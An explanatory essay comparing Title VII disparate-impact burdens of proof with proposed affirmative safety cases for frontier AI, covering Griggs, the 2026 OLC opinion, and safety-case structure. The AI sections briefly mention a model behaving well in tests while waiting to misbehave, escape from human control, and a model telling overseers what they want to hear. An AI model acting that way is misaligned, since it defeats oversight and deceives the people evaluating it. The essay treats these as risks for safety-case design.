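# Disparate-impact burden-shifting and affirmative safety cases for frontier AI models: a comparison

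## Burdens of proof, and the two rules in outline

Disparate-impact liability and the affirmative safety case are ways of making an organisation justify conduct that may harm other people. Disparate-impact liability is part of US employment law and covers hiring tests, degree requirements and other selection rules that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group than on another. The affirmative safety case is a proposal for companies that build the most capable AI models, and its advocates took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both depend on the burden of proof, the legal rule for which side has to prove its case, but they use it in nearly opposite ways.

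Suppose a company gives every applicant for a warehouse job a written test. It has used the test for three years without asking anyone's permission, and it may keep using it. A rejected applicant then discovers that one racial group passes far less often than another, and she sues. The company has to defend the test only if she can prove that disparity.

Under an affirmative safety rule, an AI developer that has just trained a new model and wants to sell access to it must show that the risks are acceptably low before releasing it. The developer must show this even though the model has hurt nobody, since nobody outside the company has used it.

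### What a burden of proof is

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), traced the confusion through the nineteenth century and distinguished the two. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A party can meet the burden of production and still fail to meet the burden of persuasion. For example, an employer that calls one manager to testify that a test is useful has produced evidence, but the judge may not believe the testimony.

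Courts had largely cleared up the ambiguity by the early twentieth century, but it survives in ordinary argument and matters for AI. Someone who wants developers to "bear the burden of proof" might mean only that they should publish their test results, or that they should bear a burden of persuasion and have to convince somebody with the power to refuse.

The burden of persuasion decided one of the two claims in *Greenwich Collieries*. Michael Santoro injured his back and neck at work. Within a few months doctors diagnosed nerve cancer, and he died soon afterwards. His widow claimed benefits, arguing that the injury had disabled him and caused his death. An administrative law judge at the Department of Labor found the evidence on each side equally convincing. The Department then had a "true doubt" rule, under which a tie went to the claimant, so the judge awarded benefits. Although the medical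 evidence had not changed, a court of appeals reversed the award. The Supreme Court agreed, because federal administrative law places the burden of persuasion on the party who seeks an award.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before the party with the burden of persuasion wins. In most US civil cases the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. As LexPlug's brief of *Greenwich Collieries* explains, a standard of proof can apply only to a burden of persuasion, because a party that only has to produce evidence does not have to convince anyone.

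A higher standard of proof also makes it matter more often who bears the burden. Suppose a judge puts the probability that a practice is harmful at *p*, and the standard of proof is *s*. If the challenger bears the burden, the practice falls only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the defender bears it, the practice survives only when the probability that it is harmless, 1 − *p*, is greater than *s*. With *s* at 0.5, roughly the ordinary civil standard, the two arrangements give different results only at an exact tie. With *s* at 0.9, they give different results for every value of *p* from 0.1 to 0.9. Judges do not really assign numbers this way, but under a demanding standard the burden still decides every case in a wide middle range, and an honest assessment of a new technology may well fall there.

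A rule can also shift the burden on a single issue through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law assumes until the party it disfavours disproves it. The other claimant in *Greenwich Collieries*, Andrew Ondecko, had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and had black lung disease. Regulations presumed that the mines had caused the disease in any miner who had it and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, so the other side had to show that they had not caused Ondecko's.

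The default outcome is what happens when nobody proves anything. Unlike the burden of persuasion, it applies even when there is no hearing. An employer can keep using an unchallenged hiring test indefinitely, even if a court would have struck it down, whereas a model without a safety case stays undeployed, even if it would have done no harm.

The default outcome also helps to settle who bears the burden of persuasion. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education case, the U.S. Supreme Court put that burden where it usually falls, on the party seeking relief. It called decisions that place the whole burden on the opposing party from the outset "extremely rare". Which party is seeking relief depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a developer may release a model unless a regulator obtains an order against it, the regulator is seeking relief, but if release requires approval, the developer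 is. An approval requirement could therefore put the burden on developers, as affirmative safety does, without departing from the ordinary rule. This is an inference from the Court's reasoning in a case that did not concern AI.

### A disparate-impact challenge

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute against workplace discrimination, and it applies to employers with fifteen or more employees. Under the statute, a protected group is a set of people who share a race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for such a group under a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not the employer intended it. The challenger, or complaining party, may be an employee, a rejected applicant, the Attorney General or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that administers the statute.

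*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out three steps for a challenge that reaches trial. First, the challenger must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call this a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to require an answer. Second, the employer must demonstrate business necessity, which requires the practice to be job-related for the position and consistent with the needs of the business. Third, if the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by demonstrating that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote the current burdens of proof into Title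 VII in 1991.

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, defines "demonstrate" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. When the burden moves to the employer, the employer must therefore persuade the judge as well as produce evidence. The applicant loses if the judge cannot decide whether the warehouse test causes the gap in pass rates. Once the applicant has proved this, the employer loses if the judge cannot decide whether the test has anything to do with warehouse work.

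How far this remains true in practice is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, also argued in the same opinion for a much weaker version of the rule, under which employment practices would be presumed to be job-related. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place, as the *National Law Review* noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to a second *National Law Review* article, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). For now, mainly private plaintiffs and the states are left to bring challenges.

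### A safety case submitted before deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model can leave the frontier because other developers have built better ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition but refers to frontier AI "systems". That word is useful because the public usually receives a model together with its safeguards and terms of access, and the risk depends on all of these. The paper defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real-world tasks, which can range from offering paid access through a company's servers to publishing the model outright.

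A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to whoever has the authority to make the decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer convincingly shows otherwise. This closely resembles a rebuttable legal presumption against the developer, although "safe enough" means only that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the developer does not have to prove that nothing can go wrong.

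Affirmative safety puts the burden of proof on the developer by requiring it to show that its risks are below set limits, instead of waiting for others to show danger. Under this requirement, a developer cannot deploy a model if its safety case is unconvincing. A safety case alone imposes no such burden, because a developer could publish one and release the model immediately.

A burden of persuasion also requires a decision-maker to persuade. In a disparate-impact case that is a court, which has no stake in the hiring test. For frontier models, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use safety cases to check compliance with legal requirements, or a company could use them internally, with its own board as the decision-maker. If the board decides, the same organisation both bears the burden and judges whether it has been met, and the requirement is only as strict as the company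 chooses to make it. Independent review can help, but the company still makes the decision if the reviewer can only advise.

### Five points of comparison

Few writers have compared these two rules directly, so this comparison is largely inferred from the terms of each. Most of their differences fall under five points.

| Point of comparison | Disparate-impact challenge | Affirmative safety case |
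|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what starts the duty to justify | A challenger proves that a practice causes a disparity | The developer plans to deploy a frontier model |
| Content of the proof: what the party with the duty must show | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The risks of the system are acceptably low in a stated setting |
| Search for alternatives: who must find a less harmful option | The challenger, once the employer has justified the practice | No separate step in the basic form |
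| Default outcome: what happens if nobody proves anything | The practice continues | The model stays undeployed |
| Timing: when the justification falls due | After the practice is in use and someone has challenged it | Before deployment |

The five features are connected, but a law can adopt some without the others. A legislature could let developers release models freely and then require a full safety case as soon as a regulator found evidence of danger. That rule would have the content of a safety case, but its trigger and default would be much closer to those of employment law. A legislature could also require employers to justify their hiring tests before using them. Anyone who argues that one field should copy the other therefore needs to specify which of the five features it should copy.

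The evidence in the two kinds of case differs most in timing. A disparate-impact case deals mostly with measurable outcomes that have already occurred, such as the pass rates of the last thousand applicants, while a safety case deals with outcomes that may occur. Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safety case is meant to rule out such harm before there is any record of it.

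The division is not strict. A court that strikes down a hiring test also protects future applicants, and a safety case draws on tests that the developer has already run. But the developer has to argue from those tests to conditions that do not exist yet, while an employer defending its warehouse test does not have to forecast what the test will be able to do next year. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case in which the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and must prepare a new case once improvements exceed that allowance.

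## How a disparate-impact case moves the burden between the parties

Title VII did not mention disparate impact when Congress passed it in 1964. Courts worked out who had to prove what over the next two decades. Congress wrote most of their rules into the statute in 1991, after the Supreme Court had changed one of them.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) began at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Thirteen of those 14 sued. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Duke Power had openly discriminated by race until Title VII took effect in July 1965. It employed Black workers only in the plant's labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments.

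In 1965 Duke Power stopped confining Black workers to the labour department, but it began to require a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer from there to the better jobs in other departments. It had required one from new recruits to those departments since 1955. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests for any job outside the labour department. That September it let existing employees without diplomas qualify for a transfer by passing the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

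The best-known figures in the case come from a footnote and do not describe Duke Power's applicants. Census data from 1960 showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people had passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The Court did not need more direct evidence because the appeals court judges had agreed that white employees did far better on the company's requirements. The Court attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools.

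Both lower courts found no sign that Duke Power had adopted the requirements to discriminate, and the court of appeals upheld them for that reason. The Supreme Court accepted the finding and mentioned, as a sign of good faith, that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition when undereducated employees took high school training. All eight justices who took part still ruled against the company, because they thought Congress meant Title VII to address the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

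Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had put the burden on the employer to show that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". No provision of Title VII contained those words, so the Court had to infer the rule. It relied heavily on a provision that lets employers use professionally developed ability tests that are not designed, intended or used to discriminate. Duke Power argued that this provision protected its tests. But the Senate had defeated an earlier version after critics objected that it would protect any professionally designed test, good or bad. The EEOC read the version that passed as covering only job-related tests, and the Court deferred to the agency.

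This history explains why a test has to be job-related better than it explains why the employer has to prove that it is. One practical reason for putting the burden on the employer, which the Court did not spell out, is that the employer chose the requirement and should know what it is for.

A Duke Power vice president testified that the company thought its requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing satisfactory work and winning promotion. This evidence suggested, but did not quite prove, that the requirements were unnecessary. The employees did not have to prove it because the company bore the burden of proof.

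### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

*Griggs* supplied only the first two steps of the three-step test, though people often credit it with all three. Duke Power failed to justify its requirements, so the Court had no reason to ask whether a less harmful requirement would have served the company. The rules on business necessity and on alternatives then changed separately.

| Authority | Who must persuade the judge about business necessity | Who must persuade the judge about alternatives |
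|---|---|---|
| *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) | Employer | The question did not arise |
| *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) | Employer | Employer |
| *Albemarle v. Moody* (1975) | Employer | Challenger |
| *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) | Challenger | Challenger |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Employer | Challenger |

In *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a case about seniority rules at a tobacco company, a federal appeals court made the absence of alternatives part of the employer's defence. An employer had to show that its purpose was important enough to outweigh the racial effect, that the practice achieved the purpose, and that no acceptable alternative would achieve it at least as well with a smaller racial effect.

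The last of these is hard to show because the employer must prove a negative. Suppose the warehouse company proves that its written test picks out good workers, and the rejected applicant suggests a practical exercise instead. If the judge cannot tell whether the exercise would work as well with a smaller gap in pass rates, the company loses under *Lorillard*.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a case about employment tests at a paper mill, the Supreme Court gave the challenger the task of showing that another selection method would also serve the employer's legitimate interests without a similar racial effect. This task arises only once the employer has proved that its test is job-related. The warehouse company now wins on the same evidence about the practical exercise.

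*Albemarle* also made it less clear whether disparate-impact law exists to detect hidden intent or to remove unjustified barriers. The Court described the existence of a better alternative as evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination, which supports the first view, although an employer might keep an inferior test out of habit. *Griggs*, where the doctrine began, supports the second view, because the company lost despite its good intentions.

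*Wards Cove* made disparate-impact cases harder for challengers in several ways. The employer ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The court of appeals had treated this contrast as a prima facie case. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that employers might adopt racial quotas to stay out of court if they had to defend themselves whenever their workforce was unbalanced. It held that the challenger must identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity.

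The Court also changed the second step so that the employer bore only a burden of production on business justification, and the burden of persuasion stayed with the challenger throughout. This would have mattered in a case like *Griggs*, where the vice president's testimony was at least some evidence of a business reason. If that had been enough to meet Duke Power's burden, the employees would have had to persuade the judge that diplomas and intelligence tests did not serve the company's needs.

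Congress reversed this part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges, the Act returned the burden of persuasion on business necessity to the employer but kept the requirement to identify the practice that caused the disparity. It also put the third step into the statute for the first time. Congress did not define alternatives, but told courts to apply the law on them as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

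That date leaves it unclear how good an alternative has to be. *Wards Cove* required it to be as effective as the employer's own practice, taking cost and other burdens into account, and Congress told courts to use the earlier law. But four justices had already treated cost as relevant in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), before the cut-off. Their opinion lacked a majority, so it did not settle the law.

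### The three steps in the present statute

The current rules are in section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the United States Code. Suppose the warehouse company gives applicants a written test and then an interview, and hires a much smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants.

At the first step, the rejected applicant must persuade the judge that a particular practice causes the disparity. She cannot rely on the company's hiring totals alone, because the whole gap might come from the test or from the interview. But if she can show that the parts of the process are inseparable, she can challenge the whole process as a single practice. She could do this if, for example, a manager combined test answers and interview impressions into one unexplained rating. If the judge remains undecided about the cause, the company wins and can keep the test without explaining it. The company can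 also avoid the second step by proving that the test does not cause the disparity.

If she succeeds, the company must persuade the judge that the test is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The evidence must concern that position, so showing that the test identifies good accountants would not justify using it to hire warehouse workers. Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", so courts have had to decide how strong the connection between the test and the job must be. If the judge remains undecided, the applicant wins without having to suggest another way of hiring.

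The applicant has the burden again at the third step. She must demonstrate that an alternative practice is available, and the company must have refused to adopt it. The statute does not specify when the refusal has to happen, which matters if nobody suggests the alternative until the lawsuit. If the judge is unsure whether the alternative would serve the company's needs, or whether it would reduce the disparity, the company wins.

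A judge who is unsure about all three steps must therefore rule for the company, because the applicant has not proved causation and so the company never has to justify the test.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's reading

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether these provisions were constitutional as her agency had interpreted them. The Office replied on 9 June that they were not. It proposed a reading of Title VII that it considered constitutional and that would weaken the challenger's position at each step.

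Under its first limit, on business necessity, an employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel would also presume that common requirements such as aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation are job-related. Only an irrational or arbitrary practice, with no plausible connection to the job, could lead to liability.

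Duke Power required an aptitude test and a high school diploma, and both kinds of requirement are on that list. The company's belief that they would improve its workforce might well count as a rational business purpose. The employees could still try to rebut the presumption with the satisfactory record of workers without diplomas, but the burden of doing so would be theirs. In 1971, by contrast, the company lost because its own evidence was too weak to meet its burden. The employer would keep the burden of persuasion in name, but it would have so little to prove that the challenger would have to prove most of the case. In practice this closely resembles *Wards Cove*, which Congress overruled on this point.

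The second limit is strict causation. The challenger would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices. She would also have to allege specific facts to support this in her complaint, usually before she has access to the company's records. Much of this follows *Wards Cove* and the words of the statute, but the Office of Legal Counsel does not resolve what counts as an "external factor". The Supreme Court traced the gap in *Griggs* to segregated schools, which Duke Power did not run. If unequal schooling counts as the cause of a gap in test scores, an employer could defeat many challenges at the first step. Those challenges could go ahead if the cause is instead the employer's decision to reject people with low scores.

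Under the third limit, the challenger must prove that an alternative would be equally effective for the employer, including on cost. The statute does not contain the words "equally effective"; the Office of Legal Counsel inserted them in brackets when it quoted the provision. The Office would also reject an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", which seems to raise the standard of proof. A judge might think it 60% likely that the practical exercise would work as well as the written test, which would satisfy the ordinary civil standard, and still accept that reasonable people could disagree. On the Office's reading, the challenger would apparently lose.

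### The constitutional argument and the replies to it

The Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection prohibits intentional racial discrimination by government but does not require equal results. The Office of Legal Counsel builds its argument on this distinction. It argues that the government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and may not avoid that rule by pressing private companies to discriminate. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer is exposed to a lawsuit. The cheapest protection is to balance results across racial groups, which means making decisions based on race. The office concludes that a statute that creates this pressure causes the conduct the Constitution forbids.

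The Office of Legal Counsel proposes to treat disparate impact as a tool for detecting practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It does not conclude that the courts must strike down the whole doctrine, because it follows constitutional avoidance, the principle of preferring a plausible reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional problem. Under the proposal, the challenger would not need direct proof of motive, but she would have to rule out the innocent explanations. If a practice has a sensible business purpose and no equally good alternative exists, the employer probably adopted it for that purpose.

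*Griggs* is the most obvious obstacle to this reading, because the employer lost despite a finding that it did not intend to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was still a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its workforce and introduced the new tests on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Supreme Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and held that this was no defence.

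The 1991 Act is another obstacle, because Congress stated that one of its purposes was to codify the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* had required a practice to serve the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. Congress overruled that case for being too favourable to employers, so it is hard to believe that the same Act adopted a test under which a practice need only be convenient. The Office of Legal Counsel can cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court wanted defendants to have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies. But that was a housing case, and the Court recognised disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, although it warned that liability based on statistics alone would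 raise serious constitutional questions.

The claim about pressure on employers is harder to assess. Instead of using quotas, an employer worried about a lawsuit can check whether its test predicts good work, or drop a useless test for everybody. Title VII also discourages race-based responses, since an employer that discards results because of race can face a claim of intentional discrimination, as New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Office of Legal Counsel replies that such cases only prove that the pressure exists. It also argues that a change that applies equally to everyone is discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

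Much of the dispute depends on whether that last argument is right. If it is, almost any attempt to reduce a disparity is suspect, and an employer may be breaking the law by replacing its written test with a fairer one. Otherwise, disparate-impact law mostly pushes employers towards changes they are free to make. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court largely accepted officials being aware of race when they choose race-neutral ways to deal with a problem, though the present Court may be less accepting.

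The best evidence for the Office of Legal Counsel's position is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision about a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to cover discriminatory results. The Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It could treat Title VII the same way but has not yet done so, and Title VII, unlike the voting provision, explicitly requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity. The Office's opinion is a strained interpretation of the 1991 Act, but it may turn out to be a reasonable prediction of what the Court will do.

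### Who has to follow the opinion

Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds 2012 Criminal Records Guidance* (2026) describes Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, as an attempt to limit disparate-impact liability across the federal government. In December 2025 the Justice Department relied on the order to remove disparate-impact rules from its Title VI regulations. Title VI is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. The department could do this because Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI. Under Title VII the liability comes from the statute, so no agency can remove it by changing its rules.

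The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion has the same limits. Federal agencies customarily follow the Office's advice, so the opinion affects which cases they bring and what guidance they issue, but judges do not have to follow it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's interpretation. The Office cites that decision against the EEOC's old guidance, but the decision also lets judges reject the Office's new reading. Judges are still bound by the Supreme Court's decisions and by the burdens in the 1991 Act.

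A private challenger must still file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue under Title VII. The agency can investigate the charge or issue a right-to-sue letter, which allows her to take the employer to court herself. In October 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicts that the agency will keep issuing letters instead of pursuing disparate-impact charges about such records. It also predicts that employers will cite the withdrawal in private lawsuits as a reason to reject these claims, and that challengers will reply that the withdrawal leaves the case law unchanged.

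Congress's allocation of the burden of persuasion therefore has not changed, but an individual applicant must now usually find a lawyer, obtain the employer's data and pay for a statistical analysis without the agency's help. The default outcome matters more as a result, because an employer does not have to justify a practice that nobody can afford to challenge.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rules, and Illinois will write the doctrine more broadly into its employment law from June 2027. An employer operating in several states may therefore have to justify a test to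 a state agency even though the federal agency no longer seeks a justification.

### The withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which broadly means showing with evidence that it measures something relevant to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the Guidelines demand far more than business necessity requires. It also objects that they make employers identify which part of a hiring process causes a disparity, when the statute gives that task to the challenger.

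The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would remove the interpretive parts, which explain how to identify a disparity and justify a test. It had planned to finish the rule in November and put it into effect in January 2027, but no report of its publication had appeared by 5 December 2026. The National Law Review notes that the Commission must also vote before the rule can be published. Until the rule takes effect, the EEOC's version of the Guidelines remains in place for private employers. The Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Labor have already removed the Guidelines from their own regulations.

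Withdrawing the Guidelines will not relieve employers of their burden at the second step, and may make that burden harder to plan for. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers will lose a safe harbour, a recognised way of showing compliance, while still facing liability under the statute. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' methods because they reflect decades of case law and professional practice, but employers will have less assurance that following them is enough.

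A separate proposal, which the EEOC has not yet issued for public comment, would remove the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, which make employers keep data that can be used to compare a selection procedure's effects by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC is also trying to abolish the annual report in which larger private employers give their headcount by job category, race and sex. It sent a rule to do this to the White House on 9 November, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

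Losing the applicant data would probably hurt challengers more than losing the annual reports. *Wards Cove* already prevents them from relying on the make-up of a workforce alone, so at the first step they often need records of who took a test and who passed it. Some employers will keep such records anyway, partly to defend themselves, but the National Law Review suggests that they analyse the data under attorney-client privilege, which could keep the analysis from challengers. If employers stop collecting the data, an applicant may be unable to prove a disparity that exists, in which case the employer will not have to justify its test.

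## How an affirmative safety case works

Missing data usually helps the employer in a disparate-impact case, but it hurts the developer under an affirmative safety rule. Engineers and regulators developed the safety case for industries where a single accident can kill many people. In 2024, researchers published the first full proposals for applying it to frontier AI.

### Origins in nuclear power and other hazardous industries

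The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to a fire at the Windscale site eight years earlier. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move from compliance-based to goal-based regulation. A compliance-based regulator writes detailed rules and checks that operators follow them, while a goal-based regulator sets goals and requires each operator to choose how to meet them and explain why its choices are good enough.

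The reasoning was that operators know their own plants best and that detailed rules soon go out of date in a fast-changing industry. Buhl and colleagues add that design rules did little to encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. Employers such as Duke Power likewise know their own operations best.

Britain mostly extended the requirement to other industries after people had died. It did so for railways after the King's Cross station fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The requirement also covers installations that have never had an accident. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they grant a licence to build or operate.

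There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support them, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners have an obvious reason to favour their own methods. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork that nobody uses to improve safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan brought this danger to public attention.

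### The proposals of 2024

In early 2024, a California bill asked AI developers for a "positive safety determination" but was vague about what would justify one. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tried to clarify this in *Safety Cases*, published that March. The paper is mainly about the arguments a developer could use to show that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, dealt more directly with the burden of proof. They proposed that regulators set limits on particular risks and that developers show they are within those limits. In October of that year, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and governments could use safety cases. They divided a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the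 case is valid.

The burden varies between proposals. Under one option that Buhl and colleagues discuss, developers would have to submit safety cases to a regulator that had no power to restrict deployment, so developers would bear only a burden of production.

### Setting the limits

Under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, the regulator acts first. It names the categories of risk that concern it and sets an acceptable-risk threshold for each. They suggest eight categories, including these four:

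| Risk | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons create a major global security risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control on a wide scale | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI causes widespread, significant increases in discrimination in hiring, policing or other important areas | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation causes an economic shock for which society has not prepared | 1 in 1,000 |

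Wasil and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations. A real rule would at least have to specify a time period. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they cite as a precedent, wants reactor designers to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. The AI limits do not specify whether they apply per year, per model or per company. If each model may carry a 1 in 100,000 risk and developers release twenty models in a year, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 5,000.

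Other illustrative limits differ widely. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a system's deployment, a hundred times the table's limit for biological weapons. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is already unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues also recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. By that principle, it is odd that the table sets the same limit for loss of control, which could end in human extinction, as for biological weapons.

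The limit on discrimination overlaps with Title VII. A developer would have to show before release, even if no one had complained, that its model was very unlikely to make hiring more discriminatory on a large scale.

The regulator chooses the limits, so the developer has nothing to prove at this stage. If the regulator cannot settle on a number, it can use a qualitative standard such as "no unacceptable risk". In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer this for now because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model's risk against a numerical limit. A qualitative standard leaves much to the reviewer's judgement. Goemans and colleagues also assume that whoever sets the standard has already considered the benefits of AI, so the developer cannot make up for a weak case by showing that its model is useful.

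### Stating the claim and its scope

The developer states what it intends to prove, in terms specific enough to test. It might claim that a particular model, available to paying customers through the company's servers for the next year, stays within the risk limit for biological weapons. A claim that the model is safe would be too broad to test.

The scope of a safety case specifies the system, its safeguards, who will have access, how long the case lasts and which later changes would require a new one. Clymer and colleagues count the people and software around a model as part of the system, such as the contractors who check outputs that a filter has flagged. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that other people have downloaded, so Goemans and colleagues expect a case for a published model to cover risks further into the future.

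A developer that cannot tell how a model would behave in some setting has to leave that setting out of the claim or find more evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable systems may have to write separate cases for specific applications instead of one for general release. This roughly resembles how Title VII ties an employer's evidence to a particular position.

### Building the argument

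The argument breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument, and illustrate them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. An AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might be dangerous if it were free to act, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it from doing harm.
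- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe despite the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the head of the security company says that the diamond is safe. Human reviewers rely on the judgement of another AI system that has proved credible.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. Inability is the easiest to establish, but developers can no longer argue it once a model has the dangerous ability. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, partly because a model might behave well during tests while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

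*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies a wider range of arguments, including those by comparison and those from compliance with recognised standards. On Buhl and colleagues' account, a safety case has to be about outcomes, so compliance alone could not be enough. The developer would also have to explain why following the standard keeps the risk low.

The developer bears the burden of proof for every step, including the claim that it has not overlooked a major danger. If the reviewer cannot tell whether the list of dangers is complete, the case is unconvincing even if the developer has addressed every danger on it. The developer must also show that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

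### Supplying the evidence

Wasil and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. One of these, behavioural evidence, comes from a model's outputs. For example, testers can try to provoke dangerous answers or run a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice helps train a model and an expert then checks the result. The expert can see whether the model has learned the task or just learned to say what the novice wants to hear.

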